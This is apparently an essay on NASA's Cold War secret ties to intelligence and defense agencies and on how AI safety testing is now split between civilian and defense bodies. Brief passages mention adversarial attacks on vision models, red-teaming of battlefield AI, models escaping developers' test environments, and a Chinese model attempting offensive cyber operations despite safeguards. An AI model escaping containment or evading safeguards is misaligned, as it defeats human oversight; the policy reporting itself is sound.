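The CIA wanted expert help in return. Its analysts had to infer a Soviet rocket's capabilities from photographs, radio signals and other fragments, and NASA employed people who built rockets. At first the CIA asked for help when it needed some. In November 1962, for example, its director asked Dryden to comment on a draft estimate of the Soviet space program.

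The arrangements became more permanent in 1964, when NASA lent two engineers from its human spaceflight office to the CIA's new center for analyzing foreign missiles and spacecraft. They worked there full-time, helping to study Soviet human spaceflight and passing on information from NASA. The loans continued into the late 1960s, but David could not find out exactly what the engineers contributed.

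In July 1965 NASA and the CIA agreed to set up eight joint panels on different aspects of flight and space, which would meet once or twice a year. The CIA would keep all the records, and NASA's part would be "purely consultative and advisory in nature". That wording let NASA help with intelligence analysis without being responsible for the conclusions. The panel on the Moon and planets first met in June 1966. Very few of its records have turned up, so it is hard to judge how useful the panels were.

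The longest-lasting project was at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia. In 1963 the CIA asked a small group of engineers there to study Soviet aircraft, missiles and spacecraft. They built models of these vehicles, often from classified photographs, and tested them in Langley's wind tunnels under secure conditions. The tests showed how the real craft would behave in flight. The engineers briefed the CIA's director in 1968 and, over the years, other intelligence agencies, the armed services and contractors. The project ended in the 1980s.

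Langley had tested designs for the American military since its NACA days, and NASA's aeronautics centers kept helping to develop nearly every American military aircraft. They did much of this work openly, and David found that almost nobody criticized it. The tests of Soviet vehicles were the same kind of work, but for a different customer.

### What did the Space Act allow?

David concludes that NASA "did not always adhere to its guiding principles" and that the civilian and national security programs "had too many common interests and activities to remain truly apart". He told his publisher, the University Press of Florida, that the "depth and scope" of the secret relationships surprised him most. Obradovic praises his research but finds little interpretation in the book and regrets that he relied on documents without interviewing anyone.

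David's conclusion convincingly describes what happened. A camera that can photograph an airfield from orbit can also photograph a crater, and the same engineers can analyze an American rocket or a Soviet one. But he holds NASA to a stricter separation than Congress required. The Space Act called for civilians to direct civilian space work, but it also called for NASA and the defense agencies to share discoveries, and for close cooperation among "all interested agencies", a phrase broad enough to include the CIA.

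By that standard, the Act allowed most of the secret work. The reconnaissance cameras were the kind of military technology that Congress wanted NASA to know about, and the Act let NASA keep classified details from the public. This exception for classified information also covered the classified Shuttle flights and the limits the NRO placed on NASA's pictures of the Earth.

NASA's help with intelligence analysis is a slightly harder case. Studying Soviet missiles was "primarily associated with" defense, so under section 102(b) NASA should not have been in charge of it. NASA never was, because the CIA asked the questions and wrote the conclusions. Testing the UPWARD camera in Earth orbit might have raised a more serious problem, since NASA would have been flying a spy camera over other countries, but NASA dropped the plan before anyone had to decide.

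Of these ties, only the U-2 cover story clearly conflicted with the Act's purpose. NACA made its 1956 announcement before the Act was passed, but NASA made its statements of May 1960 afterward. NASA's duty to publish had exceptions for secrets, but nothing in the Act authorized it to tell the public things it knew to be false. It would be a weak defense to say that the duty covered only NASA's own activities and that Powers was flying for the CIA, because NASA had just told the world that he was doing weather research for NASA.

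David's explanation also fits the U-2 cover story least well. Common interests explain why NASA wanted the E-1 camera, but NASA did not need the U-2's spy flights, and the CIA could have explained them differently. The Air Force's weather service was already part of the cover story and could have told it alone, and Killian and Land had proposed telling the truth. The CIA used NASA's name because it was convenient, and NASA's leaders allowed it to do so.

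David suspects that NASA still works secretly with the intelligence agencies. His book stops at the end of the Cold War because he could find no declassified records of later work, so outsiders cannot yet check whether any such work was legal.

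## How free was NASA to publish its data and work with other countries?

NASA published most of what it learned in space and showed many of its flights live. But the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies restricted its pictures of the Earth and some measurements that could help aim a missile. Most of these restrictions were secret, so people outside the government learned of them only decades later.

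The contrast with the military program was especially sharp in 1961. That January, in a memorandum published by Richelson, the Pentagon's head of public affairs told Kennedy about a "severe reduction" in what reporters would learn about the Samos spy satellite. On 5 May, NASA launched Alan Shepard, the first American in space, on live television. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet Union had announced Yuri Gagarin's flight only once he was in orbit. By broadcasting live, NASA risked a public failure like the 1957 explosion of the first Vanguard rocket, which people across the country had watched.

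NASA estimated that 650 million people, a little under a fifth of the world's population, watched the first Moon landing in July 1969. The Apollo astronauts brought back 842 pounds of rock and soil. NASA lent samples to laboratories in many countries and traded some with the Soviet Union in 1971.

NASA also began working with other countries early, launching Ariel 1, which carried British instruments, in April 1962 and Canada's Alouette 1 that September. Such projects usually needed only an agreement between the two countries' agencies, because Eisenhower had refused to read the Space Act as requiring a treaty for each one. In July 1975 an Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz. Fifteen countries later became partners in the International Space Station.

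It is hard to know how much of this freedom NASA owed to being civilian. The Navy ran Vanguard, and the project's scientific data were public too. But a military program might have had more trouble keeping tracking stations in other countries, as Boone had argued in the dispute over Gemini.

### The 20-meter limit

On 4 August 1965 NASA and the NRO agreed to limit the cameras that NASA could point at the Earth. David, who published the agreement, writes that it restricted them to the equivalent of 20-meter resolution from low orbit. The limit did not affect weather satellites, because their pictures were far coarser.

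Resolution is the size of the smallest detail a camera can distinguish. At a resolution of 20 meters, two sheds 10 meters apart merge into one blur. Runways, harbors and large fields are easy to see, but a bomber 50 meters long covers only two or three distinguishable spots, too few to tell it from an airliner. CORONA's cameras could resolve about 3 meters at the time, which gave roughly 44 times as many spots in the same area (20 ÷ 3, squared).

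The agreement specified low orbit because the smallest detail a camera can resolve grows in proportion to its distance from the subject. A camera that could resolve details 20 meters across from one height could resolve only those 40 meters or larger from twice that height.

The agreement also limited how precisely NASA's satellites could point and how steadily they could hold their position. If a camera 200 kilometers up swings by a thousandth of a degree, its view of the ground shifts by about 3.5 meters. A spy satellite, unlike a weather satellite, has to be steadier than that while it takes a picture. NASA also had to tell the NRO about its "reconnaissance-related activities", a term the agreement defined broadly.

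The intelligence agencies had a political and a technical reason for the limits. If NASA released clear pictures of sensitive places abroad, the Soviet Union might renew its efforts to restrict observation from space. If NASA openly used cameras as good as the secret ones, other countries could work out what American spy satellites were able to see. They could then improve their own satellites or learn to hide from the American ones.

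The political reason was disputable even then, because civilian pictures might instead help the world get used to observation from space. According to Richelson, an April 1962 policy paper, apparently by the CIA, considered whether the government could defend spy satellites by pointing to the civil uses of satellite photographs. A program that published useful pictures of crops and coastlines would have strengthened that defense.

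In 1966 NASA was planning flights in Earth orbit with leftover Apollo equipment, and some of the cameras it wanted to carry could capture much finer detail than the 20-meter limit allowed. The secretary of state asked an interagency committee to study the problem. In July the committee endorsed a carefully managed program of civilian photography, for political as well as scientific reasons, but kept the limit. It expected to relax the limit later if technology advanced and no foreign government reacted badly.

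That September NASA and the Defense Department agreed on a system for reviewing all of NASA's work on observing the Earth from space. One of the resulting committees was a joint body of NASA and the NRO. Between May 1968 and May 1969 alone, it reviewed papers for a United Nations conference, approved plans for the Landsat satellite and examined the technology of astronomy satellites, since their telescopes could also be pointed at the Earth.

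The 20-meter limit affected Landsat very little. The first Landsat, launched in July 1972, resolved about 80 meters. Its main users were interested in crops, forests and minerals, and needed wide coverage in several colors more than fine detail. Canada, Brazil and Italy built stations to receive the pictures directly. Anyone could buy copies, and since 2008 the American government has provided them for free.

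The intelligence agencies also came to use Landsat pictures, although when they looked at the first ones in August 1972 they found no current need for them. After NASA launched Landsat 2 in 1975 and began photographing foreign farmland extensively, the CIA routinely used the pictures to estimate the Soviet wheat crop. It got this intelligence from an open civilian program without any secret arrangement, but the Soviet Union could buy the same pictures.

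In May 1978 Carter signed directive PD/NSC-37, which allowed NASA to use resolutions as fine as 10 meters, case by case. David thinks the likely reasons were that no foreign government had reacted strongly to NASA's pictures and that NASA wanted to fly sharper cameras on the Shuttle. The lack of a strong foreign reaction suggests that the agencies had been too cautious, but the evidence is weak because NASA had published only pictures that met the agencies' conditions.

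American rules could not bind other countries. France launched SPOT 1 in 1986 and sold pictures with 10-meter resolution to anyone who would pay. Private companies now sell pictures with a resolution of about 30 centimeters, and The Space Review notes that many of the old concerns have subsided as a result.

### Who checked the astronauts' photographs?

An astronaut with a handheld camera could photograph whatever passed beneath the window, which made crewed flights harder to control than satellites. In August 1965 the crew of Gemini 5 took pictures for both civilian and military experiments, and NASA and the NRO reviewed all of them together. On 18 December William Raborn, the director of central intelligence, set up a regular review in which the intelligence agencies would see all the astronauts' photographs before the public did, beginning with those from Gemini 6 and 7, which had both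 flown that month.

The reviews continued for ten years, through the joint flight with the Soviet Union in 1975. Starting with Apollo 6, an uncrewed test in 1968, NASA also had to submit its plans for photographic experiments before each mission. The Space Act's exception for classified information covered the reviews because officials could classify a picture after an astronaut had taken it.

The agencies sometimes made exceptions to the resolution limit. Skylab, NASA's 1973 space station, carried an Earth Terrain Camera with a resolution finer than 20 meters. NASA got permission for it in 1971 from the 40 Committee, a White House group that also approved covert operations. In return, intelligence officials reviewed the plans for its use in advance and the pictures before NASA released them.

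David found very little information about which photographs the agencies withheld. The released records do not show whether they held back only a few pictures of missile sites or a large number of useful ones. NASA's crews knew in advance that officials would look at their pictures, which could also have affected what they chose to photograph.

Routine reviews did not continue into the Shuttle program, but they returned briefly after astronauts photographed some Soviet facilities in December 1983 and NASA released the pictures. In February 1984, John Poindexter, the deputy national security adviser, asked NASA's administrator to work with the defense and intelligence agencies on reviewing future photographs. The press reported that officials checked the pictures from the next three flights. The United States had by then admitted to having spy satellites, so officials could no longer justify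 such checks as a way to hide that the satellites existed.

### Data that could guide a missile

Some of the hardest arguments were over geodesy, the measurement of the Earth's size, shape and gravity. Geophysicists wanted these measurements for research, and the military wanted them for aiming long-range missiles, which can miss if the target's position relative to the launch site is not known exactly.

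A missile steers by instruments that measure its acceleration but cannot detect gravity, so its guidance computer has to calculate the pull of gravity from a model of the Earth. A small error in the model causes an error in the missile's speed and direction, and the missile lands in the wrong place.

In 1960 NASA and the Defense Department started a joint geodetic satellite program called ANNA, after the Army, the Navy, NASA and the Air Force. The Pentagon wanted to classify most of the data. NASA refused to take part on those terms, and many civilian scientists supported NASA. Harold Brown, who ran research at the Pentagon, wrote to Kennedy's science adviser about the dispute in December 1961. The Pentagon eventually agreed to treat most of the data as unclassified, and NASA joined. Only one ANNA satellite reached orbit, in 1962. It carried flashing lights, which observers at different stations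 could photograph against the stars to work out the distances between the stations.

NASA had gotten its way on the ANNA satellite project by refusing to join. But the agreement covered only that shared satellite, and the Pentagon was also collecting measurements from its own satellites, including CORONA. In 1964 NASA and the Pentagon began a larger joint program, which launched five satellites over the next four years. The Navy had a say in their orbits because it wanted data that would make its submarine missiles more accurate. The Pentagon mostly refused to share raw data from its own satellites, and it classified any processed results that were better than those the joint program could produce alone.

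Civilian scientists therefore had good data, but not the best, which the military kept. In November 1968 Paul Nitze, the deputy secretary of defense, described the dispute to President Johnson and suggested ways to deal with it. David found no sign that anyone acted on Nitze's suggestions.

The next dispute concerned ocean measurements from GEOS-3, a NASA satellite due for launch in April 1975. Its radar altimeter sent a pulse straight down and timed the echo to find the satellite's height above the water. Scientists could subtract that height from the satellite's known orbital altitude to get the height of the sea surface. Because the sea bulges slightly where gravity is stronger, such as over an underwater mountain, they could use these surface heights to map gravity.

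Both the American and Soviet navies could use such a map to make submarine-launched missiles more accurate. The Pentagon asked NASA to encrypt the data, avoid collecting it over areas where Soviet missile submarines operated, or delay the launch until the Pentagon and NASA could agree. It also wanted encryption for the data from SEASAT, an ocean satellite planned for 1978 with an even better altimeter.

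NASA rejected these requests but agreed to restrict the release of GEOS-3 data from areas where Soviet submarines operated. Scientists would get unencrypted data from the rest of the ocean. This was a real concession because it withheld some of a civilian satellite's data from the public for a military reason.

The military considered measurements from SEASAT too dangerous to publish, but NASA would not accept encryption on the satellite. In 1976 NASA offered to change the orbit so that the data would be less useful for missiles. The Pentagon turned down the offer that December because the original orbit would give the best data for the Navy's own missiles.

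The dispute reached the White House after Carter took office in January 1977. Brown was now secretary of defense, and the department's new civilian leaders did not think the data from either satellite would help the Soviet Union. In May Carter ordered the free release of all altimeter data from both satellites, including the GEOS-3 data that NASA had agreed to restrict.

Science benefited from Carter's order, which came after the Pentagon had decided there was no risk. NASA had not persuaded the military to accept a risk for the sake of open research. If Brown and his colleagues had agreed with their predecessors, Carter would have had to choose between scientists and missile experts, and NASA might well have lost.

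Because NASA owned the satellites, the Pentagon could not simply order encryption, as it could on its own satellites, and NASA's refusal kept the question open until new officials reconsidered it. By contrast, when the Navy launched its own altimeter satellite, Geosat, in March 1985, it classified the first 18 months of data and began releasing them only in 1990.

### A compromise over radar pictures

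SEASAT also carried a synthetic aperture radar, which raised a different problem. This type of imaging radar sends pulses to one side of the satellite's path and combines echoes received at many points along it, producing images as sharp as those from a much longer antenna. It works at night and through clouds. The NRO had tested one in secret in 1964, but SEASAT's would be the first to fly openly in space.

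The Joint Chiefs of Staff worried that the radar could observe American forces, though they did not consider the technology itself sensitive. Defense officials feared that another country might command the satellite to photograph American bases. They wanted NASA to encrypt both the commands sent to the satellite and the pictures it sent back.

NASA opposed encryption and offered less drastic protections. According to a Defense Department memorandum of December 1977, NASA agreed to install a device that would block unauthorized commands, and it would not routinely make pictures of the United States. It would also tell the Pentagon 24 hours in advance what it planned to photograph, which presumably gave commanders time to move or cover equipment.

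The compromise dealt with the specific danger the military had identified and left most of the data open. It worked partly because the dispute was over a narrow risk, that a foreign government could command the radar, which a device could prevent. Ocean maps would have been harder to protect, because no device could make them useful to geophysicists but useless to a navy. The arrangement was barely tested, since SEASAT reached orbit in June 1978 and a short circuit ended its mission that October.

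### Congress restricts work with China

The earlier disputes were about which data NASA could release. Since 2011, Congress has also restricted whom NASA can work with, through a condition on the agency's funding called the Wolf Amendment. Representative Frank Wolf of Virginia, who wrote it, chaired the House subcommittee that funded NASA.

Under the fiscal 2026 funding text, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for 8 January, NASA and the White House science office may not spend money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" or a Chinese-owned company unless a new law specifically authorizes it. NASA also may not host official Chinese visitors at its facilities. Congress has to renew these restrictions when it funds the agency.

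An exception allows NASA to go ahead if it consults the FBI and certifies that the activity poses no risk of giving China technology, data or other information with implications for national or economic security. NASA must also certify that the activity will not involve knowing contact with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. It must send the certification to the appropriations committees and the FBI at least 30 days before the activity, with details such as the agenda and the main participants.

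NASA has occasionally cooperated with China under these rules. In 2019, for example, it arranged with China for an American spacecraft in lunar orbit to observe the landing site of Chang'e 4, the first probe to land on the far side of the Moon. But "no risk" is a demanding standard, and few officials would want to sign such a statement. The Space Review says the amendment falls short of an explicit ban but has discouraged nearly all potential cooperation between NASA and China.

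*NASA Compliance Updates*, written by Northwestern University for its researchers, says that NASA money cannot support a paper whose authors all come from American and Chinese institutions. Adding authors from a third country generally makes the paper multilateral, and so acceptable. Because the rule depends on institutional affiliation, a Chinese citizen studying at Northwestern can work on a NASA grant, but an American who also holds a post at a Chinese university cannot.

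The Wolf Amendment does not make data secret. Northwestern's researchers may use data that a Chinese institution has posted publicly, but may not sign an agreement with the institution to get more. In the 1970s, officials argued about whether particular measurements could improve a missile, but the amendment covers a NASA-funded study of distant galaxies as well as one of rocket engines, unless NASA certifies an exception.

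The rule extends to pure science, including work with the James Webb Space Telescope. Cowing (2026), in *JWST Cycle 6 Call for Proposals Policy Update [China]*, reprints a notice from NASA and the institute that runs the telescope's science program. Astronomers in China can apply for observing time alone or with American partners, and the usual committee will judge their proposals. If a proposal succeeds, the team can use the telescope but cannot receive funding.

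Members of Congress have complained that NASA enforces the amendment too weakly. In February 2026 Senator Charles Grassley and Representative John Moolenaar wrote to the agency about possible violations, citing a paper that acknowledged NASA funding but listed only Stanford and Chinese authors. In May the House Select Committee on China, which Moolenaar chairs, announced a review that had found hundreds of NASA-supported publications that might break the rule, some of them involving institutions connected to China's defense industry (*Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security*, 2026).

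Wolf wrote the foreword to the committee's report and argued that "openness does not mean the absence of rules". He has a fair point, since the Space Act always had exceptions for security. But a count of publications cannot measure the harm the collaborations did. The papers were available to anyone, so any danger lay in what the researchers shared while working together. Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* describes an event, held almost 15 years after the amendment became law, where officials debated whether to repeal it.

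The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would in effect extend the Wolf Amendment to all federally funded research, according to the Washington Post, as cited in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists*, 2026). The rule would also give political appointees more power over grants. *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (Song, 2026) reports nearly 500,000 public comments. The Post analyzed 50,000 of them and found about 88 percent negative. The budget office planned for the rule to take effect in October 2026, but a temporary funding law delayed it until December.

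### What changed at NASA in 2025?

In September 2025 NASA went beyond the Wolf Amendment by restricting people because of their nationality. Bloomberg first reported that the agency had shut out Chinese citizens, including those with valid American visas. NASA's press secretary confirmed on 10 September that the agency had taken "internal action pertaining to Chinese nationals", including limits on their access to its buildings, materials and computer network (AFP, *NASA blocks Chinese citizens from working on space programs*, 2025).

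Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the affected Chinese citizens lost access to computer systems and meetings on 5 September. Until then, Chinese citizens could contribute to NASA's research as contractors or students, though not as staff. The American Institute of Physics's *The Week of Sept. 15, 2025* (2025) reports that NASA would not tell the institute how many people the restrictions affected.

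Under Northwestern's guidance, a Chinese student at an American university can work on a NASA-funded project, because the Wolf Amendment's restrictions do not depend on citizenship. But NASA may bar the same student from its buildings and network, which could make some of the work impossible.

A few days before the restrictions began, President Donald Trump added all of NASA to a list of agencies that have "intelligence, counterintelligence, investigative, or national security work" as a primary function. His executive order of 28 August 2025, *Further Exclusions from the Federal Labor-Management Relations Program*, also added the National Weather Service and the units that run federal hydropower plants.

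The order was meant to exempt these agencies from the law that gives federal employees the right to bargain through unions. *NASA employees fear worsening conditions as new Trump executive order*, a Space.com article, reports that NASA replied the next day that it was working to carry out the order. AIP reports that NASA planned to cancel its union agreements and that the unions promised to fight the order in court.

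Trump's order left NASA a civilian agency. It did not amend the Space Act, transfer any project to the Defense Department or change NASA's duty to publish. The White House had a practical reason to find that security work is one of NASA's primary functions, because labor law requires that finding before a president can exclude an agency from its coverage. The order also includes weather forecasters and dam operators, which suggests a very broad idea of national security. Still, the finding fits poorly with the Space Act, which divides space work by purpose.

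## How is AI safety work divided between civilian and defense bodies today?

In the United States, presidents and cabinet secretaries have assigned AI safety research by memorandum and executive order, because no law divides it the way the Space Act divides space work. This research involves making AI systems behave as intended, and measuring and reducing the harm they could do. The assignments changed several times in 2026. A small civilian center tests AI models and publishes some of its findings. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's codebreaking and cybersecurity agency, is in charge of secret tests. The companies that build the strongest models deal with both civilian and defense bodies.

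None of the American bodies has a duty to publish as broad as NASA's:

| Body | Who controls it | What it must publish | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, the US civilian center | Commerce Department | No set duty to publish test results | Classified material and companies' secrets |
| NSA, for its tests of AI models | Defense Department | Nothing | The tests are classified |
| DARPA | Defense Department | No general duty, but university basic research is normally open | Classified and export-controlled work |
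| Super Intelligence Force | The president and his chief of staff | No duty announced | Classified material |
| UK AI Security Institute | Britain's science ministry | No legal duty to publish test results | Security-sensitive results and companies' secrets |
| European AI Office | European Commission | A list of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks | Trade secrets and security-sensitive information |
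| AI companies | Their owners and boards | In the EU, a summary of their training data | Most technical details |

### The American civilian center

The center began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after a 2023 executive order. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

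NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the center as the AI industry's main government contact for testing. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of AI abilities that could threaten national security, especially in cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, helps industry write voluntary standards and opposes foreign regulation that it considers burdensome.

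This job is narrower than AI safety research as a whole. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center: spreading the use of AI across the economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. Much of this is economic or security policy, even though a civilian department runs the center.

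The center used to publish test results for American models. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart released joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told the center to stop publishing its reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's account, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser about these reports. In its release of the letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) stressed that both government and industry need to evaluate advanced AI.

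The center still publishes some of its work, although the Associated Press reported in November that it had stopped publishing its research altogether (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). It assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, and announced the assessment on its website. On 24 November it released a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives someone attempting a task. The public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The center has also worked with Scale AI, which prepares data and tests for AI developers. In October Scale published a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

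So the center still publishes methods and some findings about Chinese models. The main loss is that it no longer regularly publishes results for the American models that most Americans use. Even its work on Chinese models is not fully public. In a 13 August letter, Khanna (2026), a Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, complained that the center had refused to publish findings on how Chinese AI manipulates content.

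The center's independence is also in doubt. Its director left within days of his appointment in April. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Khanna cites press reports that the White House forced out both Fall and his predecessor. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

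Critics fear that this arrangement will let politics or the industry's interests influence the center's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. It needs the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

### Joint tests and secret tests

The center lacks some of the knowledge it needs to judge dangerous abilities. For example, a tester needs classified information to decide whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon would help someone build one. The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce brings in agencies with that knowledge.

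The civilian institute founded the TRAINS taskforce in November 2024 and has chaired it since. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members, including the Pentagon's AI office, the NSA, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The members develop tests together, assess national security risks and carry out red-teaming, in which testers act like attackers. Their subjects range from biology and cybersecurity to conventional military capabilities. By May 2026, more than 10 agencies were taking part.

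That month the center signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Executive Gov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports. TRAINS was to examine models before their release, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, but the government did not disclose the terms or explain what would happen if a model did badly. Khanna's letter cites later reports that the center had removed documents about its agreements with companies.

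The taskforce was created to help carry out President Joe Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI (NSM-25), which no longer applies. The memorandum made the civilian institute the government's main contact with companies for voluntary safety testing. It gave classified testing to other agencies, with the NSA responsible for cyber risks and the Energy Department for nuclear ones.

Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is addressed to 15 officials, not including the commerce secretary, and does not mention NIST. The president's main policy on AI and national security no longer gives the center a role, but the center kept its mandate, which includes working with the Defense Department and intelligence agencies on evaluations.

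Three days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that moved some testing toward the intelligence agencies. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency, to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST is only one of several bodies the three agencies must consult.

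Under the order, a company may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Gizmodo reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system. The government can share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not have to publish them.

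The rules for this testing are partly secret. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the White House cyber office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

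There are good reasons to keep some tests secret. A detailed report on how a model breaks into a power company could help an attacker do the same, and a test loses its value if developers can train their models on the questions. But these are stronger reasons for withholding particular questions and answers than for withholding a model's overall results or the rules for testing it.

### Safety research inside the Defense Department

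The Defense Department also does AI safety research, because commanders need AI systems that follow orders and do not fail unexpectedly. NSPM-11 directs agencies to prioritize research on "reliability, robustness, steerability, and controllability". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability means the ability to monitor and correct a system. Civilian researchers study the same two problems under the names "alignment" and "control".

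The memorandum allowed some of this work to become public. It gave the NSA and the other responsible agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, which White House officials would review before publication "where appropriate". It also called for a classified annex on sensitive issues.

DARPA, formerly ARPA, has published a good deal of research on making AI dependable. Researchers in its program Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception studied how small changes to an input can cause a model to make errors. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can make a vision system misclassify it as a different sign. The researchers built Armory, a software tool that runs the same attacks against different defenses to compare them fairly, and released the code for anyone to use. In a newer program, AI Quantified, researchers are looking for mathematical ways to predict when an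 AI system will work or fail.

This openness depends partly on the kind of research. Under a 1985 directive from President Ronald Reagan, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should use classification if it needs to control them. Much university work for DARPA falls under that rule. DARPA's SABER program, by contrast, is building a team to attack AI systems meant for the battlefield. Its general methods could be published, but a list of weaknesses in working weapons would help an enemy.

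Defense and civilian agencies also publish some general good-practice advice together. In autumn 2026, the NSA's AI security center joined CAISSI and other agencies in issuing public advice on preparing for and managing AI incidents (NSA, 2026).

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

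Two of the task force's members run civilian agencies, and Trump promised that it would consult consumers, religious organizations, public interest groups and companies. But the official in charge oversees the intelligence agencies, and the announcement named no members from NIST or its AI center.

CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, was also missing from public discussions of the White House's AI task force. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts worry the task force could struggle to work with the operators of power grids, hospitals and other essential services without CISA, which normally deals with them.

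Some members of Congress want more testing, whoever coordinates it. In October Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to set federal safety standards and require independent tests. CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reports that they also wanted agencies to check more rigorously whether models can escape developers' closed test environments.

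By November the White House said that Trump had formally established the task force and had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on AI's risks. In September he had asked leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not explained how it will check whether they do.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain keeps its main AI safety institute in a civilian ministry but gives it close ties to the security services. The government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then science minister, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home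 Office, the interior ministry. Its partners include the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the armed forces, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

The institute publishes research on how AI systems behave and how to keep them under control, as well as reports on what the strongest models can do. In 2024 it released Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use. It also funds outside research on alignment. Companies give it access to their unreleased models voluntarily, so it has to protect their secrets to keep that access. It can also hold back results that would help an attacker.

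British and American testers still work together. NIST lists a joint test by the two institutes among its recent news, and Khanna's letter cites their preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The institutes found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

The British institute moved closer to security work when it was renamed, but it still publishes research on alignment and other questions that the American center's mandate hardly mentions. The word "security" in an institute's name is therefore a poor guide to its openness, which probably depends more on its budget and its ministers' support.

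Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defense or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whether a public agency or a private company uses them. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, so the EU leaves these systems to national governments and international law.

The AI Act's exclusion for systems used "exclusively" for defense is narrower than the Space Act's exception for work "primarily associated with" defense. A system sold to both armies and hospitals must meet the AI Act's civilian rules. If an army lends a purely military system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, that use also comes under the Act.

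The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can demand information and evaluate models itself. The Commission must publish a list of the general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Developers must publish a summary of the data they used for training, and they send more detailed safety information to the AI Office, which must protect trade secrets and public security. The AI Act gives regulators much more information than it gives the public, and neither has a right under the Act to information about a purely military system.

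### Companies that work for both sides

Private companies own the strongest AI models today, and both civilian and military government testers need their cooperation. In 1958, by contrast, the government owned or paid for most of the rockets that NASA and the Pentagon wanted. The AI companies also sell to the military. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 reports that in May 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, agreed with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks.

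A company and a security agency can work together without sharing all their secrets, as Anthropic has done with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons. In 2024 the agency began testing, with the company's permission, whether Anthropic's Claude models could reveal dangerous information. The two then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. The aim is to answer a student who asks how a reactor works while refusing someone who asks how to build a bomb.

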